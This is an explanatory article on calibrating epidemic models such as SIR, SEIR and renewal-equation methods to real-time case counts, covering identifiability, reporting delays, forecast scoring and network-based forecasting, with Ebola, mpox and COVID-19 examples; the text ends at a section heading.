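# Fitting epidemic models to an emerging disease in real time, and what network measurement adds to short-term forecasts

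## How a spreading model is fitted to incoming case counts

An epidemic model is a set of equations that describes how an infection spreads through a population. Most models in use today descend from W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick's 1927 theory. They divide people into compartments according to whether they can catch the disease, can pass it on, or can do neither, and calculate how quickly people move from one compartment to the next. Modellers know these rates roughly in advance for a familiar disease such as measles, but for a new disease they have to estimate them from the case counts that health departments publish during the outbreak, and update the estimates as new counts arrive.

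Officials usually want a model to estimate cases, admissions or deaths for the coming weeks. In *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, a guide for American health departments, Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of estimate. A forecast states what will happen, while a scenario projection computes what would happen under stated assumptions, for instance that nobody changes their behaviour, or that transmission falls by a quarter next Monday. They call spreading models "notoriously poor at forecasting", because conditions soon depart from the model's assumptions, and consider them much better suited to scenarios. If people stay at home and the epidemic shrinks, a forecast of continued growth was wrong, but a projection of growth without countermeasures may still have been sound.

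### The SIR model in daily steps

The simplest compartmental model has three groups: susceptible, infectious and removed, hence SIR. The removed are those who have recovered with immunity, have died, or for some other reason no longer infect anyone. Let N be the size of the population, and S(t) and I(t) the numbers of susceptible and infectious people on day t. Then

S(t+1) = S(t) − β · I(t) · S(t)/N

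I(t+1) = I(t) + β · I(t) · S(t)/N − γ · I(t)

and the removed are whoever is left. The transmission rate β is the number of people an infectious person infects per day when everyone around is susceptible; the factor S(t)/N lowers it as susceptible people become scarce. The removal rate γ is the fraction of infectious people who leave that group each day.

Textbooks mostly write these equations in continuous time, but daily steps suit outbreak work better. *Back to the Roots*, which adapts the 1927 theory to COVID-19, points out that authorities publish data by the day and that a model in whole days is easy to program. Prasse, Achterberg and colleagues (2020) also used daily steps in *Network-Based Prediction of the 2019-nCoV Epidemic Outbreak in the Chinese Province Hubei*.

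Suppose a city of a million people has 100 infectious residents, with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. On the first day, 30 people are infected and 20 stop being infectious, leaving 110 infectious residents. On the second day, 33 are infected and 22 stop being infectious, leaving 121. The number of infectious residents grows by a tenth each day as long as nearly everyone is susceptible. The growth rate r is the exponential rate at which new cases rise or fall per day. Early in an SIR epidemic, it is close to β − γ, which is 0.10 in this example.

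The reproduction number R is the average number of people one infected person infects, and R0 is its value when everyone is susceptible. In the example, a person is infectious for 1/γ = 5 days on average and infects 0.3 people a day, so R0 = β/γ = 1.5. The epidemic peaks when the susceptible share has dropped to 1/R0, or two thirds of the city, because after that each case infects fewer than one other person on average. The share z of the population that eventually catches the disease solves 1 − z = e^(−R0·z), which gives 58% for R0 = 1.5.

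A case curve shows an epidemic's growth rate but not its reproduction number. Converting one to the other requires the generation interval, which *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2026) defines as the time from the infection of one person to the infection of someone whom that person infects. Investigators rarely observe the moment of infection, so they often record the serial interval instead, which is the time from the start of the first patient's symptoms to the start of the second patient's. The two intervals differ by the difference between the patients' incubation periods.

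A given growth rate implies a larger R when generations are longer, since fewer of them fit into the same period of growth. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* describes estimating R from the growth rate and generation intervals as the usual indirect method early in an outbreak, when a direct calculation would need details of the disease that are not yet known. The estimate depends on the whole distribution of intervals as well as their average. *On the Connection Between Differential Population Growth Rate and Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) gives the two standard conversions. If every generation takes exactly the same time T, then R = e^(rT); in the SIR model, where the intervals follow an exponential distribution, R = 1 + r/γ. With r = 0.10 per day and a mean interval of five days, the fixed interval gives an R of 1.65 and the SIR model gives 1.5.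 Real intervals probably follow neither shape. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* notes that observed intervals, including those of COVID-19, can have heavier or lighter tails than the exponential distribution.

### Calibration

Calibration means estimating a model's parameters from data. The modeller assumes values for the parameters, runs the model, and converts the simulated infections into the case counts a health department would be expected to publish. The modeller then compares these with the published counts and revises the values to reduce the difference, repeating the steps until no revision reduces it further. The modeller can then run the model past the last data point to produce a forecast, and repeats the calibration a few days later when more data are available.

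Suppose the city reports 30 new cases on one day and 78 ten days later, and the modeller is sure that γ = 0.2. With β = 0.35, cases grow by 15% a day and the expected count on the later day is 121, which is far too high. With β = 0.25 it is 49, which is too low, and with β = 0.30 it is 78, which matches. Real counts scatter, so no curve runs through all of them, and the modeller also needs a rule for judging how closely a curve fits. Brouwer and colleagues treat each day's count as a random draw around the model's value (a Poisson distribution) and use a standard search routine to find the parameters that make the published counts most probable. They fit cases, hospital admissions and deaths together.

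Fitting the model means estimating both its state, which is the number of people in each compartment now, and its parameters, which are the rates that change those numbers. Early in an epidemic, an error in the state throws the forecast off by a roughly constant factor. If twice as many people are infectious as the modeller believes, there will be about twice as many infections as forecast, both tomorrow and in two weeks. An error in a parameter, by contrast, compounds daily. Some methods, such as particle filtering and the Kalman filter, correct the state with each new count instead of rerunning the model from the first day of the outbreak, and they can correct the parameters too.

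### What early counts leave open

A model can fit the case counts well even when its parameters are wrong. Parameters are identifiable if the data can single out one set of values. In the early weeks of an epidemic the data usually can't, because several sets fit equally well.

While nearly everyone is susceptible, case counts grow at the rate β − γ, so they determine only the difference between the two rates. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) gives the example of an epidemic growing at 1/28 per day, or by a factor of about 2.7 every four weeks. R0 is 1.5 if people stay infectious for 14 days, 2.0 if they do for 28 days, and 2.5 for 42 days. All three versions fit the early data equally well, but the equation for the eventual size of the epidemic predicts that 58%, 80% and 89% of the population will catch the disease, respectively.

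In principle, the curve holds a little more information, because growth slows slightly as the number of susceptible people falls. But noise is likely to hide this slowdown, according to *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections* (2020). Instead of the aggregate curve, the paper uses the times at which individuals became infected, in a model that links people by a graph of their contacts.

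Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) used simulated data to test how bad the problem can get in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*. They set β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, giving a true R0 of 3, in a population of ten million, roughly imitating New York City before its lockdown of March 2020. They added random noise to the daily counts, fitted the model, and repeated this a thousand times. The fitted pairs of β and γ fell along a narrow line of slope 1. Whenever the fit overestimated transmission, it overestimated removal by the same amount. Estimates of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data extended to the peak, by which time over half the population had been infected. The noise was heavy, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases a day that they chose for illustration, and cleaner data would narrow the range. The direction of the line, however, does not depend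 on the noise. They derived it from the SIR equations for the period up to about 80% of the way to the peak.

Their example also shows why a difference that looks informative may be useless. If both rates rise by 0.03, to 0.24 and 0.10, R0 falls from 3 to 2.4. Early on, the same number of infectious people then causes 14% more new cases each day, but the slope is exactly the same. The 14% difference would disappear if the outbreak had begun with slightly fewer infections or the health department had found slightly fewer of them, and nobody knows either number that precisely.

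In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) studied which quantities a modeller can estimate first, by measuring how much the data raise the probability of each quantity's true value. The growth rate could be estimated very quickly, and the timing and height of the peak were also comparatively well determined by the time the outbreak peaked. R0 and the final size were much harder to estimate, nearly as hard as β and γ themselves. Taking forty measurements instead of ten before the peak helped little. The study assumed that testing measured the infectious population directly and without delays, which makes its data more informative than real case counts.

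Parameter sets that give the same growth rate also give similar forecasts for the next week or two, so a short forecast can be accurate even when R0 is highly uncertain. Their long-run forecasts differ, as do their predictions of what an intervention would achieve, since isolating patients sooner changes γ and closing schools changes β.

Under-reporting is the other major source of ambiguity. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (Trejo and Hengartner, 2022) shows that if a health department finds a constant fraction of infections, the reported curve grows at the same rate as the true one. The fraction therefore can't be estimated from early growth, yet it determines how much of the epidemic is still to come. In the earlier example of a city of a million with R0 = 1.5, suppose 100,000 cases have been reported in total. If that is half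 of all infections so far, 200,000 people have been infected and the peak, at about 333,000 cumulative infections, is still ahead. If it is a fifth, 500,000 have been infected and the peak has passed. The final reported total would be about 290,000 in the first case and 117,000 in the second.

Whether later data resolve this depends on what else the modeller knows. Trejo and Hengartner prove that, if the recovery time is known, both β and the reporting fraction become identifiable once the epidemic has left its exponential phase. They estimate that the reporting fraction in the United States was between 0.3 and 0.6 from January 2020 to May 2021. Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026), in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, add a third unknown, the share of people who were already immune, and even a complete, noiseless curve of reported cases is then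 not enough to identify all three. Two sets of parameters give identical curves if they have the same value of β divided by the reporting fraction and the same value of β times the share initially susceptible. For example, an epidemic with R0 of 1.9, 30% prior immunity and 40% of cases reported gives the same curve as one with R0 of 1.33, no immunity and 28% reported. (The paper prints 1.14 and 24% for the second set, which do not satisfy its own conditions.) The two results are compatible, because prior immunity to a new virus can be assumed to be near zero, and Bergström and colleagues show that knowing any one of the three quantities determines the other two. When prior immunity is unknown, a blood survey for antibodies can supply one of these quantities.

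Without such a survey, modellers cannot resolve the ambiguity. Brouwer and colleagues estimate the reporting fraction and the size of the population at risk as a single product, because the case curve depends on the two only through that product. For other parameters that the data cannot settle, such as the length of the infectious period, they draw 500 combinations of plausible values, calibrate the remaining parameters to each, and discard the poor fits. They then project from every remaining combination, and the spread of the resulting curves reflects the uncertainty in the forecast.

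### Reporting delays

The most recent counts are the least complete because infections, recoveries and deaths take time to appear in the published count. This time is called the reporting delay. Before an infection is counted, the patient has to fall ill, see a doctor and take a test, and a laboratory has to send in the result. *Nowcasting to Monitor Real-Time Mpox Trends During the 2022 Outbreak* (Rohrer, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in New York City the median delay was 4 days from diagnosis to report, and 10 days from first symptoms to a report of when they began.

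Reporting delays can make a growing outbreak look as if it has peaked. Suppose true cases on five successive days are 100, 110, 121, 133 and 146, and the health department has so far received 100%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% of the reports for those days. Its chart shows 100, 99, 97, 80 and 58 cases, so growth of 10% a day looks like a steep decline. In early August 2022, the leaders of New York's health department were looking at mpox curves that had not been corrected for these delays when they asked whether the outbreak had peaked.

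A modeller can either discard the days whose case reports are still incomplete or nowcast them, which means estimating what their counts will be once all reports are in. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version. Past data show what share of a day's cases is usually reported by the same evening. If that share is 40% and 4 cases have been reported today, the estimate for today is 4/0.40 = 10. The method assumes that reporting delays stay the same, but they tend to change in an emergency. *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays* found that New York laboratories and clinics reported 65.2% of COVID-19 cases within five days of the test in early summer 2020 and 87.0% by September. Using the earlier share to adjust the September counts would have overestimated cases by a third.

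Records can also deteriorate as an outbreak grows. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (Overton, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happened to England's case list. At first, local health teams questioned nearly every patient, and over 90% of records had a date of first symptoms. When the questionnaires became optional, the share fell to around 50%, which by itself flattened the curve of symptom onsets. Laboratories meanwhile added a day of processing, and Overton and colleagues had to adjust the older data to match before their model could use them. They learned of such changes by talking to the people who handled the data.

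### How errors grow with the horizon

The forecast horizon is how far a forecast reaches beyond the last observation. If cases grow at rate r, they multiply by e^(rh) in h days. At a rate of 0.10 a day, they multiply by 4.1 in 14 days. Early in an outbreak, a respectable estimate might only narrow the rate to between 0.08 and 0.12 a day.

| Horizon | r = 0.08 | r = 0.10 | r = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
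| 7 days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 14 days | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 28 days | 9.4 | 16.4 | 28.8 |

The highest projection is about a third larger than the lowest at one week, three quarters larger at two weeks, and three times as large at four weeks. These projections assume a constant growth rate. People change their behavior when they hear of an outbreak, so Brouwer and colleagues consider exponential projections beyond two weeks generally unreliable. In their worked example, COVID-19 in Michigan in November 2020, they project 6,600 reported cases a day two weeks ahead, with a 95% interval from 4,100 to 12,000.

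Reporting delays lengthen the forecast horizon. In the Michigan example, Brouwer and colleagues dropped the last week of case data as incomplete, so a projection two weeks into the future reached three weeks past the last case count they used. Over 21 days, the growth rates in the table imply growth by a factor of 5.4 to 12.4.

### Measuring accuracy

The simplest measure of a forecast's accuracy is its percentage error, the gap between forecast and outcome divided by the outcome. Prasse and colleagues average it over cities. The error depends heavily on whether the forecast is of new cases or of the running total. If a region has had 10,000 cases and a forecaster expects 1,000 more but 2,000 occur, the error is 50% on new cases but only 8% on the total, because most of the total was already known when the forecast was made.

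A forecast that comes with intervals should also be tested for coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. A 95% interval should cover 95% of outcomes. When Johnson and colleagues nowcast German COVID-19 admissions, their 50% intervals covered 55% of outcomes and their 95% intervals covered 96%, so the intervals were slightly too wide. Coverage is not a sufficient test on its own, because a forecaster can easily achieve high coverage with intervals too wide to be useful.

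The weighted interval score, or WIS, deals with that by charging for width. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it for the American COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams. For one interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the interval, if it does).

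For an 80% interval from 100 to 200 cases, α is 0.2. An outcome of 150 gives a penalty of 100, the interval's width. An outcome of 230, which is 30 cases above the interval, gives a penalty of 100 + 10 × 30 = 400. The WIS combines the penalties for several intervals (eleven in the Hub's case), each weighted by α/2, with the error of the median forecast. Lower scores are better. The score is in units of cases, and for a forecast consisting of a single number it equals the absolute error. Forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by stating anything other than what they believe. The score can also be split into parts for width, forecasting too high and forecasting too low, which shows how a model went wrong.

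The WIS is measured in cases, so it rises with the size of the epidemic. Johnson and colleagues' method scored 4.05 for children under five and 45.76 for people aged 60 to 79, mainly because far more of the older group were in hospital. A score is therefore informative only when compared with another method's score on the same dates and places, and evaluators usually report the ratio of the two. The simplest method to compare against is "same as last week", which repeats the latest count. After a week of steady growth at 0.10 a day, its forecast is half the actual count, and any sensible model beats it. Around a peak, when cases barely change from week to week, it is hard to beat, and a model that extends the earlier growth will do worse.

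### Three ways to use a network

The SIR equations treat a population as one crowd in which anyone may meet anyone else. A metapopulation model gives each region its own compartments and lets travel carry infection between them, which raises the question of where knowledge of the links comes from. Network-based measurement, the use of links between people or places as data, takes three forms:

- Modellers can measure the links, for example from airline or mobile-phone records, and feed the flows into the model.
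- They can infer the links from the case counts, by working out which pattern of connections would best explain how cases rose in one city after another.
- They can use the links to choose whom to observe, on the expectation that people with many contacts catch an infection sooner than most.

A fair test of a travel network, measured or inferred, compares forecasts made with it to those from an isolated model, in which the same equations are fitted to each region separately with no links between regions. Only the difference between the two models' scores is due to the network.

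## Ebola in West Africa, 2014–15: refitting models every week

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 was far larger than any earlier outbreak of the disease. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone together reported almost 30,000 cases and more than 10,000 deaths. During the epidemic, several research groups published forecasts, most of which were too high.

Transmission kept changing while modellers were trying to estimate it, as treatment centres opened and families changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. Nobody could measure these effects in time to include them in a model. A model with a constant transmission rate, fitted to the growth of August 2014, would still have forecast growth in December, when the epidemic was shrinking. Modellers therefore either let the transmission rate vary from day to day and estimated its path, or estimated the reproduction number from only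 the last few weeks of data.

### A transmission rate that drifts

From 28 November 2014, a group at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published weekly forecasts for the districts of the three countries. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, evaluated the forecasts for Western Area, the part of Sierra Leone that includes the capital, Freetown.

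Their model adds a fourth compartment to the SIR model, for people who are infected but not yet infectious ("exposed", hence SEIR). Ebola patients spend 9.4 days there on average. The transmission rate follows a random walk on a logarithmic scale:

log β(t+1) = log β(t) + σ · ε(t)

Here ε(t) is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ, the volatility, sets how much the rate typically changes in a day. Using the logarithm keeps β positive and makes it as likely to double as to halve. The modeller estimates σ from the counts, along with the initial reproduction number, the initial number of infectious people and the amount of reporting noise.

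The fitted R for Western Area fell from 2.9 in mid-August to 1.3 in early November, 0.9 in early December and 0.3 in early February. Too few people had caught Ebola for a shortage of susceptible people to explain the fall. The fit does not identify the cause, because a single case curve cannot separate transmission in homes, in hospitals and at burials.

The forecast starts from the latest value of β, which is the least certain. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model*, explain that the counts contain almost no information about transmission during the most recent incubation period and reporting delay, which in Sierra Leone added up to about two weeks. During that time, the estimate of β is little more than a random walk. If σ is 0.1, the standard deviation of log β grows to 0.1 × √14 = 0.37 in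 two weeks, and the 95% range runs from about half to about twice the last well-estimated value. The estimate of 1.3 for early November had a 90% interval from 0.4 to 3.7, so the epidemic could have been shrinking rapidly or almost quadrupling with each generation.

Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues (2015), in *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone*, used their model's forecasts to estimate how many hospital beds each district would need. The government's patient database was reliable but delayed, so for the last one to four weeks they used the health ministry's daily situation reports instead. On 18 January 2015, Western Area needed an estimated 583 beds for people awaiting a test result and had 388. The model projected a need for 13 by the end of March. Two more weeks of counts arrived while the paper was under review. In three of the nine districts, one of the two counts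 fell below the middle half of the forecast distribution, which is no cause for concern, since half of all outcomes should fall outside that range.

### Particle filtering

A particle filter, also called sequential Monte Carlo, uses simulation to find plausible paths for a transmission rate that can change every day, because no formula gives the most probable path. It runs many candidate epidemics, called particles, side by side, each with its own state and transmission rate. When a new count arrives, the filter weights each particle by how well it agrees with the count, then draws a new set of particles at random in proportion to the weights. This tends to copy the particles that agree well with the count and remove those that don't.

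Suppose there are four particles, this week's count is 60, and reporting noise has a standard deviation of 15 cases. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that all infections are reported in the week they occur. Each particle's weight is proportional to exp(−(60 − expected cases)² / (2 × 15²)).

| Particle | Infectious people | New cases per infectious person per week | Expected new cases | Share of total weight |
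|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 19% |
| B | 110 | 0.5 | 55 | 43% |
| C | 100 | 0.7 | 70 | 37% |
| D | 125 | 0.8 | 100 | 1% |

Four draws with these probabilities might select A once, B twice and C once. D, which had a high transmission rate, is not selected, and the average rate falls from 0.60 to 0.53. The filter then changes each particle's rate by a random step, so the two copies of B now have different rates, perhaps 0.46 and 0.55. It simulates another week, and the particles are not weighted again until the next count is available. To make a forecast, the modeller keeps simulating the particles without any further weighting.

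The number of particles has to be large because, after many rounds of copying, most survivors descend from a few ancestors, leaving very few distinct histories for estimating earlier weeks. Steyn, Parag and colleagues (2025) use 100,000 particles for the examples in *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* and resample only the recent part of each history.

The filter needs a value for σ before it can start. Funk and colleagues searched for parameter values using particle Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method repeatedly proposes a set of parameters, runs the filter through all the counts, and records the average weight at each step before converting the weights into shares. High averages mean that the parameters made the observed counts probable. The method tends to keep such sets and reject others, and the spread of the kept sets shows how uncertain the parameters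 are. In Sierra Leone the group repeated the entire fit every week.

### How accurate the Western Area forecasts were

Funk and colleagues compared sixteen ways of running a fitted model forward. The transmission rate could keep drifting, stay at its latest value, or stay at an average over two or three weeks. The forecast could start from the last count or the one before, with or without chance variation in infections and reporting.

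Funk and colleagues first judged the forecasts by a stricter check related to coverage. For each week, they calculated the share of the forecast's probability that lay below the count later reported. If the stated probabilities are right, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of outcomes fall in each tenth of the forecast. The shares cluster near 0 and 1 if the intervals are too narrow, and near 0 if the forecasts are too high. They tested the shares for evenness, taking a p-value of 0.1 or more to mean no evidence of a mismatch and 0.01 or less to mean good evidence of one.

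The best version kept the transmission rate at its latest value and included no randomness. The table gives its results and compares its overall ranked probability score with those of three simpler models. This score can be read like the WIS.

| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness test, p-value | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Spread of the forecast (cases) | 91 | 150 | 230 |
| Bias | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
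| Score, drifting-rate model | 31 | 50 | 81 |
| Score, autoregressive model | 31 | 43 | 53 |
| Score, same as last week | 35 | 48 | 60 |
| Score, constant transmission rate | 97 | 120 | 160 |

The forecasts became unreliable in their third week. At four weeks, all sixteen versions failed the test with p-values below 0.01. The passes at one and two weeks are weaker evidence than the failures, because there were only 24 one-week and 23 two-week forecasts, and a test on so few can easily miss a moderate mismatch.

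Spread is the measure of sharpness, and for a bell-shaped forecast it equals the standard deviation. It grew by a factor of two and a half between the first week and the third. Bias runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 0.20 means 60% of the forecast's probability lay above the outcome. Bias kept rising, to 0.44 at five weeks. Funk and colleagues say this happened because the logarithmic scale allows some very high transmission rates and because the forecasts held transmission constant while it was falling. The second reason probably matters more, because a few extreme values raise a forecast's average a good deal but hardly change how much of its probability lies above the outcome.

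No model did best on every measure. The SEIR model with a constant transmission rate did badly throughout and missed the downturn, so letting the rate drift improved the forecasts. The autoregressive model, a standard statistical method that predicts each week's count from the previous one, contains no epidemiology. It passed the evenness test only for forecasts one week ahead, but at two weeks and beyond, both it and simply repeating the last count scored better than the epidemic model. Funk and colleagues recommend choosing first by the evenness test and only then by score, because a health ministry may need to know how likely it is to run out of beds, and forecasts that fail the test give the wrong odds. As a single-number forecast for two weeks ahead, the last count was slightly more accurate, missing by 61 cases on average against 65 for the epidemic model.

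The forecast spread also looks too large for the errors. With a standard deviation of 150 cases, a bell-shaped forecast should miss by about 120 cases on average, nearly twice the actual average error. In 2015, Funk and colleagues had entered a similar model in the Ebola Forecasting Challenge, in which teams forecast simulated epidemics. Its 50% intervals also looked too wide, covering between 50% and 60% of outcomes at short horizons and more than 70% at ten weeks. Its 95% intervals covered about 95% of outcomes at every horizon.

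The version the group published during the epidemic was not the best one. That version, which included chance variation, had a p-value of 0.02 for forecasts one and two weeks ahead and lower values for longer ones. The ranking of the versions hardly changed after the first weeks, so scoring old forecasts as new counts came in would have revealed the problem early. Funk and colleagues cannot tell whether the forecasts for other districts were better, because they saved the full forecasts only for Western Area.

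### The renewal equation

The second approach does without compartments. A person infects R others on average, and a share w(s) of those infections happens s days after the person's own infection, where w is the distribution of the generation interval. Someone infected s days ago therefore infects R · w(s) people today. If I(t−s) people were infected on that day, together they infect R · w(s) · I(t−s). Adding up all earlier days gives the renewal equation:

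I(t) = R(t) · Λ(t), where Λ(t) = w(1) · I(t−1) + w(2) · I(t−2) + w(3) · I(t−3) + …

Λ(t) is the sum of past infections, each weighted by how infectious the infected person is now. In an example from Steyn and colleagues, a quarter of intervals last one day, half last two days and a quarter last three. If 80 people were infected yesterday, 60 the day before and 40 the day before that, Λ is 20 + 30 + 10 = 60. If 90 people are infected today, R is 90/60 = 1.5.

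The earlier conversions between growth rate and reproduction number follow from this equation for particular shapes of w. If infections grow as e^(rt), dividing both sides by I(t) leaves 1 = R · Σ w(s)e^(−rs).

In practice, modellers use reported cases in place of infections and the serial interval in place of the generation interval. Constant under-reporting cancels out because it affects both sides of the equation equally. The method requires the distribution w, which for a new disease has to be estimated from pairs of patients in which one is known to have infected the other. It doesn't require the population size, the number of susceptible people or an assumption about how the disease passes from one person to the next.

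### Choosing the window

An estimate of R from a single day is too noisy to use. If the next two days in the example bring 66 and 105 infections, the three daily estimates are 1.50, 0.85 and 1.29. The usual remedy is to assume that R stayed constant over a window of several days, and to divide all infections in the window by the sum of Λ over the same days. Here that gives (90 + 66 + 105)/(60 + 77.5 + 81.5) = 1.19. The window then slides forward by a day and the calculation repeats. EpiEstim, the software introduced by *A new framework and software to estimate time-varying reproduction numbers during epidemics* (2013), made this method widely available.

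Estimating R from a shorter window of recent cases makes the estimate more current but noisier. With 50 cases in two weeks, random variation alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 14%, compared with 10% for 100 cases in four weeks. But if R is falling steadily by 0.1 a week, a four-week window overstates its current value by about 0.2 and a two-week window by 0.1. When R is near 1, an error of that size can make a declining epidemic appear to be growing.

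Modellers use different window lengths for different purposes. According to *Time-varying reproductive number estimation for practical application in structured populations*, EpiEstim's default is one week, partly because clinics report fewer cases at weekends. *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* uses five days as a compromise, and *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* uses 14 days. EpiEstim also starts from a prior assumption that R averages 5, so that users don't conclude too soon that an epidemic is under control. *Real-time estimation of the epidemic reproduction number* warns that this assumption can push estimates too high when there are few cases to outweigh it, which is more likely in a short window.

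Ebola patients develop symptoms about two weeks after the person who infected them, so the windows for estimating R have to be longer. *A simple approach to measure transmissibility and forecast incidence* (Nouvellet, Cori and colleagues, 2018) describes the renewal forecasts that an Imperial College London team entered in the Ebola Forecasting Challenge. The team estimated R over two, three and four weeks, then chose one window by judgement after reading the simulated field reports. Of 80 weekly counts, 67 (84%) fell inside the 95% intervals and 34 (43%) inside the 50% intervals.

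If the best window for each forecast had been chosen in hindsight, up to 50 counts would have fallen inside the 50% intervals. Using their judgement, the team chose that window in 9 of 20 cases. Their choices still mostly did better than picking the window that best fitted past counts. On one occasion, though, they expected transmission to fall soon because safe burials had risen, so they chose a short window with a low R, and the forecast was too low.

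### Forecasting across borders from online reports

The renewal equation can also link countries. In *Using digital surveillance tools for near real-time mapping*, Bhatia, Lassmann and colleagues (2021) did this for the West African epidemic with case counts from two online services, ProMED and HealthMap. ProMED's network of experts checks and posts outbreak reports from the press, officials and clinicians, and HealthMap combines those posts with online news. ProMED first posted about Ebola in Guinea in March 2014, five months before the World Health Organization (WHO) published its first situation report.

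In their model, infections in country j come from every country i, each weighted by the probability p(i→j) that an infectious person travels from i to j:

Λⱼ(t) = Σᵢ p(i→j) · Rᵢ(t) · Σₛ w(s) · Iᵢ(t−s)

The travel probabilities come from a gravity model, in which the flow between two countries is proportional to the product of their populations divided by their distance to the power γ. Suppose one possible destination has 10 million inhabitants and is 500 km away, and another has 40 million and is 1,000 km away. The larger country receives two thirds of the travellers if γ = 1 and half if γ = 2. Bhatia and colleagues had no travel records, so they used the case counts to estimate γ and the probability that a patient stays in the country. This counts as inferring the network from cases, although the formula fixes most of the pattern in advance.

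The model was run retrospectively, with a two-week window and a four-week horizon. Its 95% intervals contained only 48.7% of weekly counts in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Coverage was 58% in the first week of the forecast and between 42% and 49% in the next three. Coverage was 67% while the epidemic was stable, 40% while it declined and 31% while it grew. Forecasts tended to be too high during growth and too low during decline.

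Noise in the online reports explains little of the low coverage, since coverage was still only 53.7% with WHO data that had been cleaned for over a year. The model's assumptions are a more likely cause. The model holds R constant for all four weeks, so the forecast includes no uncertainty about future changes in transmission. It also treats each day's cases as a Poisson draw, which leaves out superspreading, where a few patients infect many others. The intervals were narrowest while the epidemic was growing, when interventions were about to change R the most.

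The movement part did better at predicting where cases would appear. Bhatia and colleagues raised an alert for a country whenever a chosen percentile of its forecast was above zero. One week ahead, across Africa, they raised alerts for 93.7% of country-weeks with cases and raised none for 96.0% of those without. Most of this was easy, because the three main countries had cases nearly every week. Predicting cases in a country that had none the week before is harder, and the figures fell to 83.3% and 82.0%. Weeks without cases far outnumbered weeks with them, so a false-alert rate of 18% means many false alerts for each correct one. Bhatia and colleagues also chose the percentile after the event, to give the best balance between missed cases and false alerts, so a live system would probably do somewhat worse.

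The model also estimated where imported infections had come from. In four of the five instances of international spread, it assigned the highest risk to the country that genetic and field investigations later identified as the source. The source's estimated share of the risk was above 0.9 for spread to Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, and 0.49 for spread to Mali. The Liberia result is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, because only Guinea had Ebola at the time.

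It is harder to say how much the links contributed to the case forecasts in the three main countries, because Bhatia and colleagues report no isolated model to compare with. Any model with links does better at predicting a first case, since an isolated renewal model multiplies R by zero past infections and so always predicts zero.

Other studies suggest that simple geography accounts for much of where Ebola spreads. *Spatial spread of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* found that distance, population density and border closures affected where the virus went, while estimates of movement from mobile-phone records predicted its spread poorly. Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, tested a gravity model against 15 Ebola experts during the last months of the 2018–20 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Both gave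 the probability that a health zone would have at least two cases in the following month. Across the zones in the main survey, most of them recently affected, the gravity model forecast better than every expert and better than a model that linked only neighbouring zones. Outside those zones, the experts' combined forecast was better in every month, and adding the models made it worse. Only two of the zones outside the main survey reached two cases during the study, so the second result is based on very little data.

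### Putting the two approaches together

Steyn and colleagues combine the drifting transmission rate with the renewal equation. In their primer, log R follows a random walk whose step size is set by σ, the renewal equation generates the infections, and a particle filter fits both to the counts. A small σ ties today's R closely to its recent values, as a long window would, and a large σ lets it change quickly, as a short window would. The fit estimates σ from the data, so the modeller doesn't have to choose a window. A simple version takes about ten seconds to run on a laptop.

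Their example from New Zealand's first COVID-19 wave shows how much the rest of the model still matters. R appeared to peak at 6.8 in March 2020 when they treated all reported cases as locally acquired, but at 1.7 when they counted infected travellers separately and allowed for noise in reporting. Counting travellers separately accounted for most of the difference.

Steyn and colleagues note that particle filters are common for compartmental models but rare for renewal models, which most modellers fit with EpiEstim or with packages that use other algorithms. One reason is that textbook filters are designed for models in which tomorrow's state depends only on today's, whereas in the renewal equation new infections depend on infections over many previous days.

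Forecasts remain the weak point. When Steyn and colleagues projected New Zealand's cases four weeks ahead in 2024, they let R keep drifting in the simulations. Their 95% intervals contained every outcome and were too wide. Bhatia and colleagues had held R constant, and their intervals were far too narrow. The treatment of R is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the two tests also differed in disease, data and phase of the epidemic. But letting R drift does widen the intervals, because the uncertainty of a random walk grows without limit as the forecast gets longer. Steyn and colleagues suggest a process that pulls R back towards an average level, which would stop the intervals from widening indefinitely. Funk and colleagues had proposed the same change for their Ebola model in 2018.

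## Ebola burials and mpox: fitting when the routes of transmission are unknown

Ebola spreads to people who nurse the sick and to people who wash and bury the dead. Case counts combine infections from both routes, so a modeller who has only those counts can estimate how fast the epidemic is growing but not how much each route contributes. The weekly fits for Sierra Leone's Western Area had this limitation.

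### Two routes with the same growth rate

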